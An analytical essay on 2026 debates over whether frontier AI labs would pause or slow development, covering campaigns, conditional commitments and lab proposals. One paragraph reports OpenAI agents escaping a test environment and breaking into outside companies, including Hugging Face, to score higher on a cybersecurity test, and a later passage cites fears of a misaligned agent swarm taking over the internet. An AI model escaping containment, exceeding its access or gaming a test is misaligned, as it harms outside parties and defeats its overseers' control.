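In early 2026, asking Washington for a pause looked hopeless, and a lab that did so could lose government contracts and its influence over more achievable measures. Anthropic wrote that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in federal politics. The company was already unpopular in Washington, where Defense secretary Pete Hegseth had complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", a remark reportedly aimed at Anthropic.

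This is a serious reason for caution, but acting on it means ranking the slowdown below something else, as in the fourth step of the argument. Amodei had also shown that he would damage his political standing for a policy he cared about. At Davos, when the administration was willing to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, he compared such exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Elmore told The Inside View that governments are slow enough that "you have to start asking now" for a pause. Some supporters of a pause would rather save their effort until AI is more clearly dangerous, but she said nobody will know when that moment has come. She expects a frightening incident to make the case easier, but only if people have already organised. Her argument is stronger for campaigners than for companies, since a campaign group has no contracts to lose. Still, a lab that won't ask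 for a pause until the idea is popular leaves the hardest part of winning support to groups with far less money.

### China

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. In the two-lab example, if the penalty falls on A alone, A pauses and gets 0 while B races and gets 4. The executives say they fear this outcome, so for them a purely national law fails the test in step 3.

Advocates reply that labs can ask their governments to negotiate. Elmore's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though she thinks its enforcement might be too light for AI, where secret development would be harder to spot. She told the Future of Life Institute that an agreement between the United States and China "would take us a lot of the way there". Congress could also pass a law that took effect only once China had adopted a matching one. American labs would give up nothing by supporting such a law, so it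 is a useful test of executives who cite China as a reason not to slow down.

The prospects for a treaty were poor when Hassabis and Amodei spoke at Davos. At the same meeting, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the world was "in the midst of a rupture", and Transformer judged that any agreement relying on trust in the United States was out of reach. But poor prospects give a lab no reason to leave a treaty off its list of requests.

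### Would chips keep improving during a pause?

The last objection is that a pause would increase the danger later. Hassabis said that after a ten-year moratorium, better hardware might give a gifted programmer in a garage as much computing power as a data centre has today, and the world would depend on "random actors". Researchers call this a hardware overhang. For example, if the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold in ten years.

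Elmore answered that chip progress would not continue at the same rate. She told the Future of Life Institute that data centres buy most of the advanced chips, and that manufacturers would not stockpile chips nobody was buying. She also said engineers would take other jobs and AI companies would lose funding. She did not think gaming and film animation could make up for the lost demand.

This is only partly convincing. During a pause on training, companies would still need a great many chips to run existing models. Demand for chips might fall, but it would not collapse, and manufacturers would still have good reason to improve them. Elmore concedes part of this objection. She says a pause should begin well short of the danger point to leave room for progress in the meantime, and she takes this as a reason to start early.

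The objection applies most strongly to a pause that ends suddenly. A government could reduce the danger by raising the limit on training in small steps, or by restricting chips as well as models, which Elmore says she is open to. The objection is also weaker against the slightly slower pace that Hassabis said he wanted, because training would continue and less unused computing power would build up. He could have lobbied for that pace while still objecting to a moratorium.

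## How did advocates answer the conditional remarks, and have the labs since done what was asked?

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the protest group Stop the AI Race, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. He wanted Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would stop if every other lab did, including those in the United States and China.

After Hassabis gave his qualified yes at Davos, Stop the AI Race (2026) told supporters that "public pressure works" and that he had "taken the first step". Calling his answer a first step is fair, but the claim about public pressure is doubtful. He had already said that a useful pause would have to include the whole world when he explained why he refused to sign the 2023 letter.

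PauseAI, PauseAI US and Elmore do not seem to have replied directly to Hassabis in the press. The closest thing to a reply was PauseAI's London march in February.

### The march for a promise

Stop the AI Race took Trazzi's request to the other labs. It asks every chief executive to commit to pausing if the other labs "credibly" stop, and wants independent auditors to check compliance. On 21 March 2026, about 200 people marched through San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" at the first stop. Trazzi told her that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". That was optimistic, because the labs' promises alone would not give auditors access to anyone's data centres.

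The group pressed Amodei on his Davos remarks but reported them inaccurately. In the transcript, he was confident that he and Hassabis could work things out once chip controls had taken China out of the competition, and they were discussing a slower pace rather than a pause. The group's call for the March protest said that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible, which turned his prediction into an offer and left out the chip controls. In the call for its next march, Stop the AI Race (2026) came closer to the transcript, writing that he would "figure something out" if only the two of them were in the race.

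In its second call, the group also accused Anthropic of having "quietly dropped" its commitment to pause, although Anthropic had announced the change itself. The group no longer treated Hassabis's answer at Davos as enough and put him back on the list of executives who still had to make a statement.

### Could four executives settle it among themselves?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks the executives exaggerate how hard it would be to coordinate. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei seem unable to escape the race, but they also run much of it. If they talked and decided that they all wanted to pause, she asks, could they really not persuade the other people they needed, or work out how to verify and police a deal? China's leader would have to agree too, but she asks what exactly the problem would be, and whether he would refuse to talk to them or they have nothing he wants.

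Grace's questions are fair, because a failed attempt at a deal would be better evidence of the difficulty than a prediction of failure. But the four lab leaders may have less power than she assumes. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis depend on investors or a parent company that expect progress. Musk owns more of his business, but he still needs capital from people who expect growth. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a private deal, though not to a joint request for a law.

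### Anthropic's "option" to pause

From June 2026 the labs did take proposals to governments. To judge these proposals, it helps to ask whether each lab committed itself publicly, stated its conditions, lobbied for binding international limits, and slowed its own development.

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned that this could happen within two years and called on the major labs to slow down or pause.

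Anthropic had not gone that far. The novelist Robin Sloan quotes the main passage in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Anthropic favoured giving humanity "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and promised to help build the systems needed to verify a pause. If such systems existed, it said, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

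Trazzi objected that expecting to pause is not committing to it. He is right, since a company that expects to pause can change its mind without breaking its word. But Anthropic's conditions are much clearer than anything Hassabis or Amodei said at Davos. Anthropic wanted proof that others had stopped and that nobody could use the slowdown to get ahead in secret. In the passage, it does not say who would judge that proof.

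The campaign group ControlAI was harsher. Its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* urged readers not to take "deliberately vague statements as wins", and contrasted Anthropic's hedging about a pause with its clear commitment to pursue recursive self-improvement. In an online discussion of the piece, *anthropic did not call for a pause on ai*, one commenter replied that an option to pause, though different from a pause, is still a clear and reasonable goal. The reply is partly persuasive, because someone has to develop the means of verification before a pause can rely on them.

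The Internet Governance Project (IGP, 2026) argued that the hard part is getting rival states to commit to an institution that might make them give up an advantage, and it doubted that research was the obstacle. If so, Anthropic's research would matter less than what the company asked governments to do.

Six days after the report, Amodei wrote in a new essay that it was time to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with required technical testing of frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. He was now lobbying for binding rules on dangerous models, but not on the pace of development.

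Stop the AI Race marched again on 11 July, with about 400 people and a coalition that included opponents of data centres. Sloan, who put the crowd in the "low hundreds", joined because the demand was simple and a company could meet it, though none of the chief executives had.

### A watchdog and a staff statement

Hassabis published his own plan that month. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes an American standards body, funded by the industry and answerable to the government, that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

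This was the kind of effort advocates had asked for. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, and he wanted the body to be running by the end of the year. But he lobbied mainly for testing before release. A Chinese lab that did not sell in America could ignore it, and any lab could keep training while it waited for results. He also did not promise that DeepMind would slow down if others did.

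On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. So a frontier lab did stop at least some of its training without waiting for its rivals, but it was responding to an accident and did not invite them to pause too.

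A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials.

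Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports one count in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI by then, was missing.

The signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, called the statement progress but thought it understated the danger. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares about the danger but defended the wording, because "stop" would have lost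 many signatures.

That trade-off was probably worth making, even though signing did not commit the signers' employers to anything. An international request from the staff of rival labs is hard to dismiss as one company's ploy, and a government with the tools to pace development could also use them to enforce a pause.

### Amodei's September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Two things had convinced him. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

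1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problems of verification seriously.

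Anthropic committed only to the first step, but would take it regardless of what its rivals did. That step would also help with a pause, because inspectors already working inside a lab could see whether it had stopped training. The other two steps depended on other companies and governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He also defended his refusal to back a pause in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. Now, he said, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable case against pausing in 2023, but it does not explain why the labs could not have started then on the verification and diplomacy they now say they lack.

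Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. So did Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. The heads of four leading labs now said they favoured pacing, which made the lack of a joint commitment harder to explain.

Critics thought the plan too weak or distrusted its author. McKay observed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* (2026) that none of the steps would slow AI development much on its own. Lawmakers called for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

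Stop the AI Race complained that Washington had not answered Amodei and Altman, so it appealed to San Francisco's government instead. On 17 September it marched to City Hall to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and halt frontier development in the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters. The demand fits poorly with the group's main one, because a city's order would bind a few companies and leave their competitors elsewhere free to continue, which a conditional commitment is meant to avoid.

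### The leaked bill and the second essay

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already there. It would have required the government to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Advocates who suspected that the company asked for less in private than in public now had better evidence than before.

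Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, was stronger. He wanted a federal law that mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), strongly agreed with both points. Amodei's law would also require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. To limit the pace of development, a lab that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models.

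This was Anthropic's first proposal to include a specific, binding limit on how fast labs could use AI to build better AI, but the limit would apply only to American labs. For China, Amodei relied on diplomacy and chip controls, and he welcomed an incident hotline that the US and China had agreed to set up.

Amodei ruled out a pause, however, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. The last two would hold even if every country stopped, so competition was no longer his only objection. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise does not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone decides when it applies.

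A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. This is closer to Anthropic's position in June than to his essay, but it still expresses support rather than making a promise.

Anthropic also slowed itself down a little. It delayed one pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time such measures would buy:

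| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland estimated the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The resulting delays are so short because Anthropic's researchers keep working with their older models in the meantime. These figures are medians from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that Anthropic's voluntary measures matter more as practice than as a slowdown.

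The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when "you need to stop the car". After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed in his comparison from 50 km/h to 85.

Lifland was more positive and supported much of the proposed law. But he thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Under his plan, if China were determined to race anyway, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

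### Could a lab simply stop?

The investor David Sacks has challenged the labs more bluntly, saying that if they think the race is so dangerous, they could just stop. Some safety advocates want something similar. The blogger Scott Alexander calls their strategy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and argued against it in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that Alexander still supports a global pause but objects to campaigners who put all or most of their effort into getting people to stop alone.

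Alexander wants to keep a fallback, "Plan C", in case there is no global pause. Under this plan, the more careful labs would build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as possible, use their lead to make it safe, and release it only when a less careful rival was about to catch up. A lab that had already stopped could not do this. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that in practice this is the same as the nationalist argument for racing, that the good side must get there first. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

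In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a lab announces that it has stopped work on capabilities and moves its staff to alignment and products. It defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams and invites other companies and countries to help improve the definition. If nobody follows, it starts training again.

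Irving also disputes that a conditional commitment is easier to get than a pause. To keep such a commitment, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about whether its rivals have stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. This is a problem for Stop the AI Race, whose demand depends on the word "credibly", because a lab could make the promise and then never find its rivals' pause credible enough.

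In the earlier example of two labs, Irving's plan works best if each lab prefers to pause when the other does. Lab B can then see that Lab A has stopped, which is better evidence than a promise. If B prefers to race regardless, A loses the weeks or months it waited. If A's lead is short, that could be all of it. Losing it would also rule out Plan C, so a trial pause would have to be brief.
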